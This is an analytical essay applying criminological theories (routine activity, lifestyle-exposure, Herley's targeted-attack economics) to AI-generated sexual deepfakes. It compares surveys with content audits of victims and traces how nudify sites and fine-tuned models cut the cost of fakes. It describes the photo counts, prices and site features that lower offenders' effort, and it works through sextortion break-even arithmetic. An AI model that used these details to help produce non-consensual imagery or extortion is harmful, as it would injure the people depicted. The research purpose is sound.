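# Who is targeted when AI makes image-based abuse cheap

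## Image-based abuse and routine activity theory

Image-based abuse is making, taking, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without that person's consent. Examples include a hidden camera in a changing room, a man who posts a former partner's private photographs after a break-up, and a stranger who demands money to keep a picture off the internet, which police and charities now call sextortion. The term also covers fabricated images. Researchers usually write "image-based sexual abuse", and their definitions differ in scope. Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025), in *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, start with creating, taking and sharing intimate images without consent, and threatening to share them. Their broadest definition also includes pressuring someone to send a picture and sending unwanted sexual pictures, though they left both out of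 their survey. They class AI-generated and digitally altered images under "creation", so by their definition a person who makes a fake commits abuse even without showing it to anyone.

AI-generated intimate imagery consists of fake sexual images or videos of a real, identifiable person, made with AI and without that person's consent. It is the part of the problem that has changed most. The press mostly calls these images and videos deepfakes, a word that a Reddit user coined in 2017 and that people first applied to AI-made sexual videos of celebrities. In *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence*, Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues (2025) reviewed 64 articles from psychology and the social sciences and found that researchers still disagree about the word's meaning. Some reserve it for images made with deep learning, while others also use it for ordinary photo editing. Lazard and colleagues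 also object to the term "deepfake pornography" because pornography traditionally implies consent.

To leak a real intimate picture, an offender needs the victim to have undressed in front of a camera, knowingly or not, and must have taken the picture, received it from the victim or someone else, or broken into a phone or an account to get it. An offender can make a fake from one ordinary photograph with a recognisable face in it, such as a school portrait, a staff page photo or a holiday picture that a friend posted. The old advice not to take intimate pictures therefore gives no protection against fakes. An offender who holds no real picture can also attempt sextortion by making a fake and threatening to release it.

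Offenders could now abuse nearly anyone whose photograph they can get. Which of these people they choose is a separate question, and criminologists have studied questions like it since the 1970s.

### Crime as a meeting

*Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, published in 1979 by the sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, founded routine activity theory. Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why reported crime in the United States had climbed steeply during the 1960s, although poverty, unemployment and poor schooling, the conditions usually blamed for crime, had on the whole eased. Most criminologists of the time asked what turns some people into offenders. Cohen and Felson instead assumed that some people would always be inclined to offend, and asked when they get the chance. They argued that a predatory crime happens only when a motivated offender and a suitable target come together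 in the same place at the same time, with no capable guardian there to prevent it.

In routine activity theory, the guardian is usually a householder, neighbour or friend whose presence alone deters an offender, and seldom a police officer. Online, a platform, school or payment company can act as the guardian.

Routine activity theory implies, surprisingly, that crime could rise over time without any additional offenders. After the Second World War, Americans spent more of their day away from home, largely because more married women took jobs and more young people went to college. Cohen and Felson found that the share of homes empty at eight in the morning rose by almost half between 1960 and 1971. Household goods also became easier to carry. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. Equally motivated burglars therefore met more unguarded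 houses with more portable goods in them. Cohen and Felson tested the theory by comparing yearly national crime rates with a measure of how many households were likely to be empty. The two rose together, but so did many other things in those decades, so comparing individual victims with non-victims is a stronger test.

AI tools make image-based abuse easier, much as lighter televisions made burglary easier in Cohen and Felson's account. In 2010, a boy who wanted a sexual picture of a classmate usually had no way to get one. Today he can make a fake, so a surge of fakes in schools need not mean that boys have become crueller. The theory does not rule that out either. Because Cohen and Felson took motivation as given, their theory cannot show whether the tools, and the online groups that trade the images, also lead people to want to do this who would not otherwise have thought of it.

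### What makes a photograph a suitable target

Cohen and Felson judged a target's suitability by four properties: value, inertia, visibility and access. They had burglary and assault in mind, but each property has a counterpart in a photograph of a person.

Value means whatever makes a target desirable to the offender, and it may be symbolic as well as material. A photograph's value comes mostly from the person shown and depends heavily on who the offender is. A politician's face may be very valuable to a political opponent, a former girlfriend's to the man she left, and a teenager's to an extortionist who expects the teenager to panic and pay. Value varies more than the other three properties. Later criminologists developed it into the idea of target congruence, the fit between a victim's characteristics and what a particular offender wants, resents or can exploit.

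Inertia is whatever makes a target hard to carry off or able to resist, such as the weight of a television, a lock, or the strength of a person under attack. A digital photograph has almost none. The offender copies it and leaves the original in place, so the victim notices nothing and her physical strength doesn't matter. The only remaining inertia is the work and expense of turning the photograph into a fake, and both have been falling fast.

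In Cohen and Felson's list, visibility means whether the offender can see that the target is there. Real intimate pictures have low visibility because few people know that a given person has any. Ordinary photographs are highly visible, since people post them for others to see and searching for a name often brings up a face.

Access is how easily an offender can reach the target and get away again. Privacy settings affect it directly but unevenly. Limiting an account to approved followers keeps out strangers, but not a classmate the owner approved two years ago. People also don't control every photograph they appear in, such as a team picture on a school website. Hung (2026), in *The Enforcement of Intimate Image Offences and the Effectiveness of Victim Services*, a study of Taiwan, traces much of a target's suitability to the design of platforms: images persist, copying takes almost no effort,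 default privacy settings are weak, and few services check who their users are. Hung argues this from the theory and did not measure it. The argument does show that three of the four properties can change without the person in the picture doing anything, which bears on the charge that the theory blames victims.

### Lifestyle and exposure

Lifestyle-exposure theory, developed around the same time as Cohen and Felson's theory, approaches the same problem from the victim's side. Michael Hindelang, Michael Gottfredson and James Garofalo set it out in their 1978 book *Victims of Personal Crime* and restated it in *Toward a Theory of Personal Criminal Victimization* (1980). By lifestyle they meant a person's routine daily activities, at work and at leisure. These bring some people into contact with offenders more often than others, for instance by keeping them out on the street at night or among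 people outside their family. They saw lifestyle as an adaptation to the roles that others expect of people and to constraints such as income and race, rather than as a free choice. In their account, black Americans were less able than white Americans with the same income to choose where to live, and so to keep their distance from offenders.

In a paper for *Victimology Research Agenda Development*, edited by Dahmann and Sasfy (1980) for the US National Institute of Justice, Gottfredson distinguished absolute from probabilistic exposure. Absolute exposure means the conditions logically necessary for a crime to occur, such as the existence of cars for car theft. Probabilistic exposure means the differences in opportunity among those who could be victims. Before AI tools, a person had absolute exposure to a leak only if an intimate picture of them existed. A fake requires only an ordinary photograph,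 so almost everybody now has absolute exposure, and the remaining differences are probabilistic.

There are reasons to expect such differences to be large. Gottfredson borrowed a thought experiment from the criminologist Leslie Wilkins in which you must commit a theft or a break-in within the next twelve hours. Few people, however inexperienced, would pick the victim at random. Survey data from 26 American cities also suggested that risk was uneven, since repeat victims were substantially more common than they would have been if each crime had struck independently and everyone had run the same risk. Surveys had shown that the young, the single and the poor suffered more crime, but Gottfredson acknowledged that attributing this to greater exposure was still largely an inference. Critics of the lifestyle theory complained that one can always find, after the event, something in a victim's way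 of life that exposed them. A fair test therefore has to measure exposure separately from the abuse it is supposed to explain.

### Offenders and targets who never meet

Both theories grew out of the study of crimes in physical places. When criminologists began to apply routine activity theory to the internet, some thought it needed little change. Peter Grabosky called online crime largely a case of "old wine in new bottles" and proposed the theory as a way to explain it. Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, raised the main difficulty, which is that Cohen and Felson's explanation depends on offender and target meeting at one place and time, and online they need not. Miró-Llinares and Moneva (2020), in *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime*, divide his objection into two parts. The first is that online locations come and go, and no distance separates them. The second is that time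 on the internet has no settled order like that of a town, where shops close and streets empty at known hours. Yar thought the theory's core concepts would largely transfer with adaptation, but that the differences between online and physical settings ruled out applying it wholesale.

Routine activity theory explains why crime occurs in some places and not others by the uneven spacing of offenders, targets and guardians. Online, a public photograph of a schoolteacher in Leeds is as easy to reach for a man in Manila as for one in the next street. If every offender can reach every target at once, the theory may predict more crime, but it can no longer use proximity to explain who becomes a victim.

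The usual reply is that a network takes the place of the physical meeting. Reyns, Henson and Fisher made this argument in *Being Pursued Online* (2011), building on earlier work by John Eck and Ronald Clarke about crimes without face-to-face contact. Offender and target meet by connecting to the same system, even if they use it at different times. Miró-Llinares and Moneva go further and treat a forum, a public feed or a private message thread as a "cyber place". These places differ in how long their contents last, who can enter, who is watching and what people go there to do. These differences create a kind of distance online. A locked account with two hundred followers is much further from a stranger than an open profile is, and a busy, moderated site has more people watching than an invitation-only chat group.

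This reply is harder to apply to AI-generated imagery, but it still holds. Miró-Llinares and Moneva compare the thief, who must be where the object is to steal it, to the sender of a fraudulent email, whose victim must at least open the message. The victim of a fake does not have to open anything. An offender in 2026 can find a photograph posted in 2019 on a platform that the person in it has long since left, and she may learn of the fake months later or never. The theory still applies if the photograph, rather than the person, converges with the offender. But a person's risk then depends less on their own routine, because the photograph may come from the activity of a friend, an employer or a school.

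Reyns and colleagues tested their adapted theory on 974 college students. Greater exposure online, contact with likely offenders, weaker guardianship, greater attractiveness as a target and the students' own deviant behaviour online all significantly predicted cyberstalking. This supports the theory, but only in one student sample and for an offence in which the stalker keeps pursuing the victim, which the maker of a fake need not do. However, Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, judged that neither theoretical analysis nor the empirical studies up to then had clearly settled whether the theory suits online crime. The theory has nevertheless since come into standard use, and has its own entry in an Oxford reference work, *Cyber routine activity theory* (2025).

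### Three predictions

Applied to image-based abuse, the theory yields three predictions, and each could turn out false.

The risk of abuse should rise with exposure, meaning how far a person's images and daily activities bring them within an offender's reach. People who post more photographs, to wider audiences, should therefore suffer more abuse. Based on Yar's objection, this prediction might fail. If one photograph is enough to make an abusive image and almost everyone has one online, further exposure may add little risk, and the offender's acquaintance with the victim may matter more.

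Risk should also rise with visibility, which here means the number of people who know of a person, a narrower sense than Cohen and Felson's. A member of parliament or an actress is known to more potential offenders than a private citizen, and should face more abuse for that reason alone, even if she posts nothing herself.

Risk should also rise where capable guardians are missing. Among people who are equally exposed and equally well known, those whose school, platform or police force does nothing should suffer more abuse, and for longer, than those for whom somebody steps in. Cohen and Felson argued that a crime needs all its conditions at once, so a strong guardian should also reduce the effect of exposure and visibility. The same public photograph should therefore carry less risk where guardians are strong than where they are weak.

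## What counts of victims show and why they disagree

Testing any of these predictions requires knowing who the victims are, and the two usual ways of finding out give different answers on whether most are women or men.

Content audits count who appears in abusive material found online. Lazard and colleagues cite an audit from about 2023 in which 98% of deepfakes were pornographic and 99% of the pornographic ones targeted women. Surveys instead ask a large sample of people whether they have experienced such abuse. In November 2026, a team led from RMIT University in Melbourne published a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), a news agency report on the university's statement, 7% said they had experienced it since turning 18, including 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women.

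Women make up little more than a quarter of the victims in the survey but nearly all of them in the audit. Both figures could be accurate, because the audit covers images on websites and the survey covers people who know about an image of themselves. But anyone who wants to know whom offenders choose has to decide how much to trust each figure.

### What the surveys asked

The RMIT team recruited respondents through Sago, a market research company with its own online panels. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, an article about another paper from the project, on people who commit this abuse. The sample had 7,231 people, about 2,400 from each country, and slightly more than half were women. The team chose the three countries because of evidence that "deepfake porn" draws heavy traffic there.

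The team asked about specific acts. To identify offenders, it asked how many times since turning 18 respondents had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual image" of another adult without permission. It counted respondents as victims if somebody had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them, had shared such an image, or had threatened to release one. Because the count starts at age 18, it leaves out abuse at school, which surveys of teenagers cover.

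With some 3,600 respondents of each sex, chance would shift either figure by about one percentage point, so it can't explain a gap of more than six. The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026) adds that younger adults, people with disabilities and people from culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds reported more of this abuse. Google paid for the research, and RMIT University's project page, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, lists the company's Trust & Safety researchers as collaborators. Lead author Nicola Henry used the findings to argue that technology companies should do more to prevent the abuse.

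Almost 87% of all victims named at least one consequence for their health, relationships, work or money, but women reported more negative reactions, including fear for their safety and damage to their mental and physical health. RMIT University's *Study charts rising trend of image-based sexual abuse* summarises an earlier survey of Australia, Britain and New Zealand that found the same pattern in abuse with real images. Men and women reported similar rates of victimisation, but women were more than twice as likely to fear for their safety. Other studies are less consistent. Umbach and colleagues' 2025 review of earlier work cites one in which female victims had lower psychological wellbeing than other women while male victims did not differ from other men, and another in which male victims were over five times more likely than other men to show signs of general mental illness.

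The team seems to have weighted its combined figures by each country's population, as it did in an earlier survey. Among British respondents, 6.1% admitted to creating, sharing or threatening to share AI-made sexual images, compared with 3.5% of Australians and 2.6% of Americans. The simple average of those three figures is about 4.1%, but the published figure for all three countries is 3.2%, which is consistent with population weighting. If so, the 7% figure for victims mostly reflects American responses.

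The earlier survey took place in May and June 2023. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach, Henry and colleagues used the polling firm YouGov to question 16,693 adults in ten countries, at least 1,600 in each, and 2.2% said they had been victims of "deepfake pornography". The workshop paper *AI Generated Image Based Sexual Abuse The New Frontier* explains that the team spread the results over several papers, so the 2025 paper by Umbach and colleagues uses the same respondents and does not independently confirm the 2024 one. The 2025 paper covers all image-based abuse, and 22.6% of respondents reported at least one experience, with the same rate for men and women. *Traces of Abuse* (2026), a paper on police investigations of these offences, gives higher rates for LGBTQ+ respondents (38.5%) and people under 35 (33%).

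The difference between 2.2% in 2023 and 7% in 2026 doesn't establish that AI-generated abuse tripled, though it may have. Only Australia and the United States were in both surveys, and the panels came from different companies. In 2023 the team also asked about "deepfake pornography", a term people might not have applied to their own case if, for example, a colleague had run their holiday photo through a "nudify" app.

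### What an audit counts

Audits count images or videos. If ten actresses each appear in a thousand videos, and ten thousand private people each appear in one image that never leaves a phone, an audit of public websites will find ten thousand videos of actresses. A survey will find the ten thousand private people, provided they know about the images.

Whether abuse appears to be rising or falling can depend on the unit counted, as figures from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, show. The figures cover only children, but the same arithmetic applies to counts of adults. Jacques (2025), in *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes*, gives them for the first ten months of 2024 and of 2025. Reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 to 426. Items in the most severe legal category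 rose from 2,621 to 3,086, and their share of the illegal AI material rose from 41% to 56%, which implies that the total fell from about 6,400 items to 5,500. Reports therefore more than doubled while items fell by about a seventh, and neither number measures how many children were involved.

Girls appeared in 94% of the illegal AI images in 2025. This is not an exact count of victims, because an AI image may not show a real person. Döring and Le (2026) distinguish sexual images that resemble no real person from deepfakes. Auditors of adult material have to make the same distinction, but can do so reliably only when the person is famous or the uploader names them.

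Auditors can also search only places that are open to them, such as dedicated deepfake sites, 4chan and social networks. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), for example, studied such images on X. But in the earlier RMIT survey, the most common routes for distributing intimate images were social media, email and mobile messages, and auditors can't search people's email or private messages, including group chats among colleagues.

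Public sites probably show a higher share of women than private abuse does, because of who visits them. In the RMIT-led survey, 29% of men and 8% of women said they had deliberately viewed sexual deepfakes. The most common reason was curiosity, followed by sexual gratification. Sites that depend on this audience have good reason to carry fakes of women, especially famous ones, but not a crude fake made to embarrass a man in front of his football team.

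A survey in England and Wales also differs from earlier audits, which had found that the great majority of deepfake videos online were sexual. The consultancy Crest Advisory questioned 1,700 people aged 16 and over in April 2025 for the Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. Jacques reports that 43% described the deepfakes they had viewed as humorous and 42% as political, while 21% admitted to viewing a sexual one of a stranger and 14% one of somebody they knew. Some respondents no doubt concealed what they watch. Crest's researchers also wondered whether a small share of people make and view a large share of the sexual material. If they do, an audit mostly reflects the preferences of a few prolific makers and is a poor guide to the much larger number of people who make one or two images of somebody they know.

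Both limits are inherent to audits, so there is little reason to doubt them. They are enough to explain how a site could show 99% women while many men are also victims, but they do not show that men are the majority. That claim rests on the survey figures alone.

### Images the victim never hears about

Surveys miss victims who don't know that such images of them exist, which is why Henry said the true scale may be greater than the RMIT-led results suggest. A victim may remember taking or sending a real image but usually has no such clue that a fake exists, and a fake counts as abuse even if its maker never shares it.

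Unawareness therefore certainly lowers the figures for both sexes, though nobody has measured by how much. It would explain the gap between men and women only if women were much less likely than men to find out. Surveys of victims can't settle that, but offenders' answers offer some help because offenders know whom they chose. Of the people in the RMIT-led survey who admitted sharing AI-made sexual images, 56% had shared images of men and 41% images of women. This is the best evidence that the male victims are real, but it comes from a small group. Only 3.2% of the sample, or two or three hundred people, admitted to any of the three acts, and fewer still had shared an image.

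Sharers most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. A friend usually sees a joke image of himself, since his reaction is much of the point. A man who makes sexual images of a female coworker, for his own use or to trade with strangers, has good reason to keep her from finding out. If men are more often the targets of jokes and women more often the targets of images made in secret, men will know about a larger share of what happens to them. The motives offenders gave are consistent with this, but it remains an inference because the published figures do not break down jokes by the sex of the person in the image.

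It would also fit the difference in harm. In the earlier survey of Australia, Britain and New Zealand, 38.9% of victims felt neutral or positive about their most significant experience, and some called it funny or flattering. The abuse they reported did happen, but a count that gives them the same weight as a woman who has changed jobs out of fear is a poor measure of the damage.

### Threats and bluffs

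The RMIT team had good reasons to count threats to release AI-made images as abuse, along with making and sharing them. But this affects the comparison between the sexes, because men report more threats, and victims always know about a threat but may not know about other abuse. In the ten-country survey of 2023, about one in seven adults had received a threat to share an intimate image of them, real or fake (Zheng, *One in seven adults have experienced someone threaten to share their intimate images*, RMIT). According to The New Daily (2024), the Australian figure was almost 16%, and men were more likely than women to be victims.

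In 2023, 2.2% of respondents reported some kind of victimisation through deepfake pornography, but only 1.2% said that somebody had created such images of them. Close to half of the victims were therefore counted only because the broader definition includes sharing and threats.

Some of the threats may have had no image behind them. In the later survey, 0.3% of respondents, not counted in the 3.2%, admitted to threatening people with altered images that did not exist. People who receive such threats can't tell that there is no image, so they feel the same fear and will reasonably answer yes when a researcher asks whether anyone has threatened to release a fake of them. A content audit would miss these cases because there is no image to find.

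Counting threats raises the total and probably widens the gap between men and women, but it cannot fully explain why the men's figure is higher. In 2023 men were also more likely than women to say that somebody had created a deepfake of them, a question that did not involve threats. Umbach and colleagues cite a study by Flynn and colleagues that found the same for digitally altered images in general, which men, younger people, people with disabilities and sexual minorities were all more likely to report.

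### False yeses

In any online survey, some respondents click at random to finish quickly, some give outrageous answers as a joke, and others misunderstand the question. These answers hardly matter when researchers ask about something common. But when they ask about something rare, false yeses can outnumber the true ones, because the correct answer for nearly everyone in the sample is no. Suppose that 20 people in 1,000 are victims and all of them say so. If 3% of the other 980 also say yes by mistake or as a joke, the researcher counts about 49 victims, and 29 of them are false.

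Misunderstanding is likely here. In *'It's still abuse'*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) asked the 7,231 respondents to judge invented cases and found that they condemned the abuse strongly but were not very familiar with the technology. The survey's questions about offending allowed for this. A further 1.4% admitted to acts with altered images that did not involve AI, and 0.5% were unsure whether AI was involved. Victims are less able to know than offenders, because they have usually seen only the finished picture.

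For the 2023 survey, YouGov filtered out bots and people who answered too quickly, and checked the written answers by hand. Men still reported more deepfakes than women did. Random answers alone are therefore a less likely explanation, though someone who carefully gave a joke answer would pass these checks.

Unawareness and false answers can be put together in one formula:

reported rate = true rate × awareness + (1 − true rate) × false-yes rate

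The share of people who report being victims in a survey depends on the true share of victims, on awareness (the share of victims who know what happened to them), and on the false-yes rate (the share of non-victims who say they are victims). In an invented example, 8% of one group are victims, 30% of those victims know it, and 1% of non-victims give a false yes. Aware victims make up 2.4% of the group and false answers 0.9%, so the survey result is 3.3%. In a second group only 3% are victims, but 90% of them know it and 5% of non-victims give a false yes. Aware victims make up 2.7% of this group and false answers nearly 4.9%, so the result is 7.6%. This is more than twice the first group's result, although the true share of victims is well under half as large.

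The formula can also be solved for the true rate, given a reported rate and guesses at the other two quantities. The table uses the rates that women and men reported in the RMIT-led survey, but the awareness and false-yes rates are again invented.

| Assumed awareness and false yeses | True rate, women | True rate, men |
|---|---|---|
| 90% aware and 1% false yeses for both sexes | 3.1% | 10.3% |
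| 30% of women aware, 90% of men; 1% false yeses for both | 9.7% | 10.3% |
| 30% of women aware, 90% of men; 1% false yeses for women, 5% for men | 9.7% | 6.1% |

Men are victims more than three times as often as women under the first set of assumptions, but women are victims about one and a half times as often as men under the last. The survey's answers fit all three rows equally well, so we cannot use them to determine which sex offenders target more without outside estimates of how many victims know about the abuse and how many respondents wrongly answer yes.

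The answers about offending put a rough limit on how many false reports of being a victim came from people who ticked yes to everything. Such people would also have admitted to making and sharing fakes. Only 3.2% of the sample admitted to anything of the sort, so they can't have been much more than 3.2% of it. If all of them were men, they would be about 6.4% of the men, and removing them would lower the men's figure from 10.2% to about 4%, close to the women's 3.8%. Ticking yes to everything could therefore explain the whole gap only if every admission was false and no woman made one. Some real offenders presumably answered honestly, so it can explain part of the gap at most. The limit does not apply to men who joked only about being a victim, or who honestly mistook an ordinary edited photo for an AI fake.

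Other patterns in the data are ambiguous. Men, younger people and people with disabilities were more likely to report being victims, and also more likely to report being offenders. In the ten-country survey, a majority of those who admitted threatening to release someone's intimate images said they had also received such threats. Friends trading insulting pictures would produce this overlap, but so would a small number of people answering yes to every question.

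To test whether false answers affect the gap between men and women, researchers can add a question to which nobody could truthfully answer yes, drop everyone who does, and see how much of the gap remains. It is harder to measure whether victims know about the images. A survey could ask offenders whether the person in the image ever found out, then compare the answers for male and female targets.

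Until somebody does this, the survey evidence supports only a few conclusions. Large numbers of ordinary people, including men, are victims, and the 99% in the audit describes what is on public sites. The higher rate among men is probably partly real and partly an artefact, in unknown proportions. Surveys about both real and fake images have repeatedly found that female victims suffer more than male victims.

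The awareness problem also affects comparisons other than sex. In a survey, anything that makes people more likely to discover a fake of themselves will look like something that makes offenders more likely to target them. For example, people who spend many hours online, follow many accounts and have many friends who do the same are more likely to hear about such an image. The theory also predicts more abuse of these people, so a survey that finds more of it among them could be measuring either greater awareness or more abuse.

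## How cheaper tools widen the pool of targets

Who becomes a victim also depends on how much work a fake takes. In December 2017, when Reddit users were making some of the first AI face-swapped nudes of actresses, an offender needed technical skill, a good computer and a great many pictures of the victim's face. Few people outside show business had that many pictures in circulation. By August 2024, an offender with no technical skill could make a fake from one picture for as little as six cents.

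### From thousands of photographs to one

Free software first lowered the cost of making deepfakes. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) reports that uploads of deepfakes to YouTube, sexual or otherwise, rose slightly in January 2018, when an early face-swapping program was released, and jumped a year later, when two open-source programs became popular. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that after Reddit closed its deepfake forum in February 2018, many of the forum's members moved to MrDeepFakes, a website that specialised in sexual deepfakes of celebrities and stayed open until May 2025. An undressing app from 2019 could not produce pictures of men because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

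*Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the best record of this period. It draws on the site's public pages, collected in late 2023, which listed about 43,000 videos of some 3,800 named people, with more than 1.5 billion views. Experienced members told newcomers to gather between 3,000 and 15,000 images of the target's face, from many angles and with many expressions. An actress's work produces such images, and actors made up 58% of the 1,942 people depicted most often. Members also shared ready-made sets of celebrity faces, so many offenders could use one person's work. Sets for new faces were harder to get. Only about 8% of the 326 threads in which members requested one produced a link to a file.

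People who lacked the skill to make deepfakes could pay someone else to make them. Sellers on MrDeepFakes asked an average of $87.50 for a custom video, though Han and colleagues found prices in only 58 posts, and those prices ranged from $1 to $1,500. Several buyers offered more if the target was a man, because members had fewer picture sets of men and fewer suitable videos to insert their faces into.

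General-purpose image models then made image-based abuse easier, because users can adapt them to one person's face with a little extra training. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, searched two popular model-sharing sites and found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict identifiable people. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Some makers reported using as few as 20 photographs, and according to one online tutorial, the whole process takes 15 minutes on a home computer. Anyone who downloads such a model can make any number of pictures of the person without having a photograph of them.

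Of the 2,083 models that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 96% depicted women. Most of the people were famous, partly because the larger count included only models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". Even so, more than a thousand models carried a tag for Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. It is unknown how many of the downloads led to sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models were also tagged "sexy", and well under 1% had an explicit tag, though the host's rules gave makers a reason not to advertise sexual uses. Requests on such sites are also ambiguous. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counts 321 deepfakes that users of one site offered to pay for, 289 of women and 31 of men, but only 24 of the requests were openly sexual.

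Commercial "nudify" websites removed most of the remaining effort of making a fake nude. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025) examined twenty of them as they stood in August 2024. The user uploads one photograph and receives a fake nude, in some cases within about 15 seconds. The lowest price was six cents, or nothing for users who watched advertisements, and the average was $0.64. That is less than a hundredth of the average price on MrDeepFakes, although a still image is a simpler product than a video. Some sites offered to fetch the photographs from Instagram for the user. Four never required customers to log in, even to pay, which makes the customers harder to trace. Nineteen of the twenty focused on undressing women.

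### When an offender acts

Economists and criminologists often describe an offender's decision as a comparison of gains and costs. Applied to a fake, it looks like this:

the offender acts if benefit > money + effort + risk

An offender is likely to act when the benefit outweighs the price, effort and risk. The benefit may be sexual interest, revenge, amusement or money. Effort includes learning the tools and collecting the photographs, and risk is the chance of discovery multiplied by how bad discovery would be. Because the benefit varies with both the offender and the target, a fall in price, effort or risk draws in people with weaker motives. A man who would never have paid $87.50 and waited a week for a fake of a colleague may pay sixty cents for one in an idle moment.

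Suppose that N people might target a particular person, and that each of them does so with probability p. The chance that one of them leaves her alone is 1 − p. The chance that all of them do is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A fall in cost raises p, and fame raises N.

In an invented example, 1,000 celebrities are each known to a million potential offenders, and a million private people are each known to 200.

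| Probability that one potential offender acts (p) | Celebrities targeted, out of 1,000 | Private people targeted, out of 1,000,000 | Private people's share of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 632 | 200 | 24% |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 181,000 | 99% |

In the first row, fakes are hard to make, one person in a million makes them, and most victims are celebrities. In the second, nearly every celebrity is already a victim, so as fakes become even easier to make, almost all the additional victims are private people. By the last row, private victims outnumber celebrity victims by about 180 to one.

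In every row, a celebrity is more likely than a private person to become a victim, but the ratio falls from about 3,000 at the lowest p to between five and six at the highest. The prediction that visibility raises risk therefore still holds when tools are cheap, though the effect is smaller, and it is compatible with nearly all victims being unknown to the public.

Unlike the mix of victims, the mix of images that an audit counts doesn't change with p. If each offender makes one image of each person he targets, then at p = 0.001 the celebrities appear in a million images and the private people in 200,000. An auditor who saw every image would report that 83% of them showed celebrities, although 99% of the victims were private people. A higher p multiplies both totals equally, so the share stays at 83%. Cheaper tools alone therefore can't change the mix of images that an audit finds if they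 make every target cheaper by the same proportion.

The formula assumes that p is the same for everyone and that people decide independently, and neither is exactly true. If offenders targeted only women, at twice the rate, the last row would have about 165,000 private victims instead of 181,000, because more offenders would choose somebody who was already a victim. In a school, one boy's fake may well prompt his friends to make more of the same girl, so the same number of offenders would have fewer victims, each with several abusers. Correcting either assumption would lower the number of private victims, but not by nearly enough to reverse the pattern in the table. N is also a guess, because strangers can find a private person with an open profile, though each stranger is presumably far less likely to pick her than the 200 people who know her.

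### Why most people used to escape

Cheap fakes weaken an influential explanation of why targeted attacks miss most people. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010), a computer security researcher at Microsoft, set out to explain why only a small fraction of nearly two billion internet users seemed to come to harm each year, even though many were careless. He distinguished scalable attacks, whose cost hardly depends on how many people receive them, from targeted attacks, which take some effort for every victim. One documented spam campaign, an example of a scalable attack, sent 350 million emails and earned about $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the same money would have paid for targeted attacks on 386 people, at an hour of minimum-wage labour each.

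An attacker's income is the number of people attacked, multiplied by the share who fall for it and by the average sum taken from each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people than one who attacks at scale, so she has to make up the difference on the other two factors. Personalisation can't close the gap alone, because it raised the share of recipients fooled by phishing emails from 16% to 72% in an experiment that Herley cites, a gain of four and a half times, while her reach is smaller by a factor of nearly a million. She must therefore choose people worth far more than average, because attacking anyone else isn't worth her time. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that she can do this only where value is concentrated in a few people and visible from outside, as wealth and fame are.

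The targets on MrDeepFakes in 2023 were much as Herley would have expected. Faking each person took a lot of effort, and offenders spent it on people famous enough to justify it. The ten most popular targets appeared in 400 to 900 videos each, while over 40% of the people depicted on the site appeared in only one.

Herley's argument gives private people reason to feel safe only if targeting someone takes real effort and an offender gains little from an ordinary person. Nudify websites have removed nearly all of the effort. The second condition never held for image-based abuse, because a woman's picture that is worth nothing to most offenders may be worth a great deal to a few who know her. The value is concentrated, as Herley requires, but it depends on the offender's interest in her rather than on any quality of hers.

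Those offenders also skip the hardest part of the targeted attacker's job, which is finding the right victim. Herley illustrates the difficulty in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014). Suppose that one person in a hundred is a profitable victim, and that the attacker knows some outward signs that identify one with 90% confidence. If only one person in 100,000 is profitable, the same signs identify one with only 0.09% confidence, and most of his effort goes to people who yield nothing. A student who wants a fake of someone in his seminar already knows who his target is.

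Herley analysed only crime for money and left the question of which targets are most at risk from other attacks to further research. His framework fits sextortion for money better than abuse driven by revenge or sexual interest, and the fall in cost moves this kind of sextortion from his targeted category towards his scalable one. At six cents an image, an extortionist who demands $100 recovers the price of the images if about one person in 1,700 pays. This calculation leaves out the cost of contacting people and of collecting the money without getting caught, and Herley thought that turning access into cash was usually the main obstacle. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) adds that a large-scale attack must be profitable on average, not just in a few striking cases.

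Herley also argued that an attack always costs something, because otherwise criminals would attack everyone all the time and there would be far more spam. The same holds for fakes. Almost anyone with a phone and a few cents can now make one, but most people have not, so shame, fear of discovery and lack of interest must still hold them back.

### The 4chan audit

If cheaper tools have brought private people within reach, audits should now show them among the targets. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), the largest test so far, examines a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, where users post photographs and ask others to turn them into sexual images. Unlike MrDeepFakes, the board is free and has no rule about how famous a target must be. Over 41 days, from 27 January to 8 March 2026, the researchers collected 3,661 threads containing 80,366 posts and nearly 50,000 images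 and videos.

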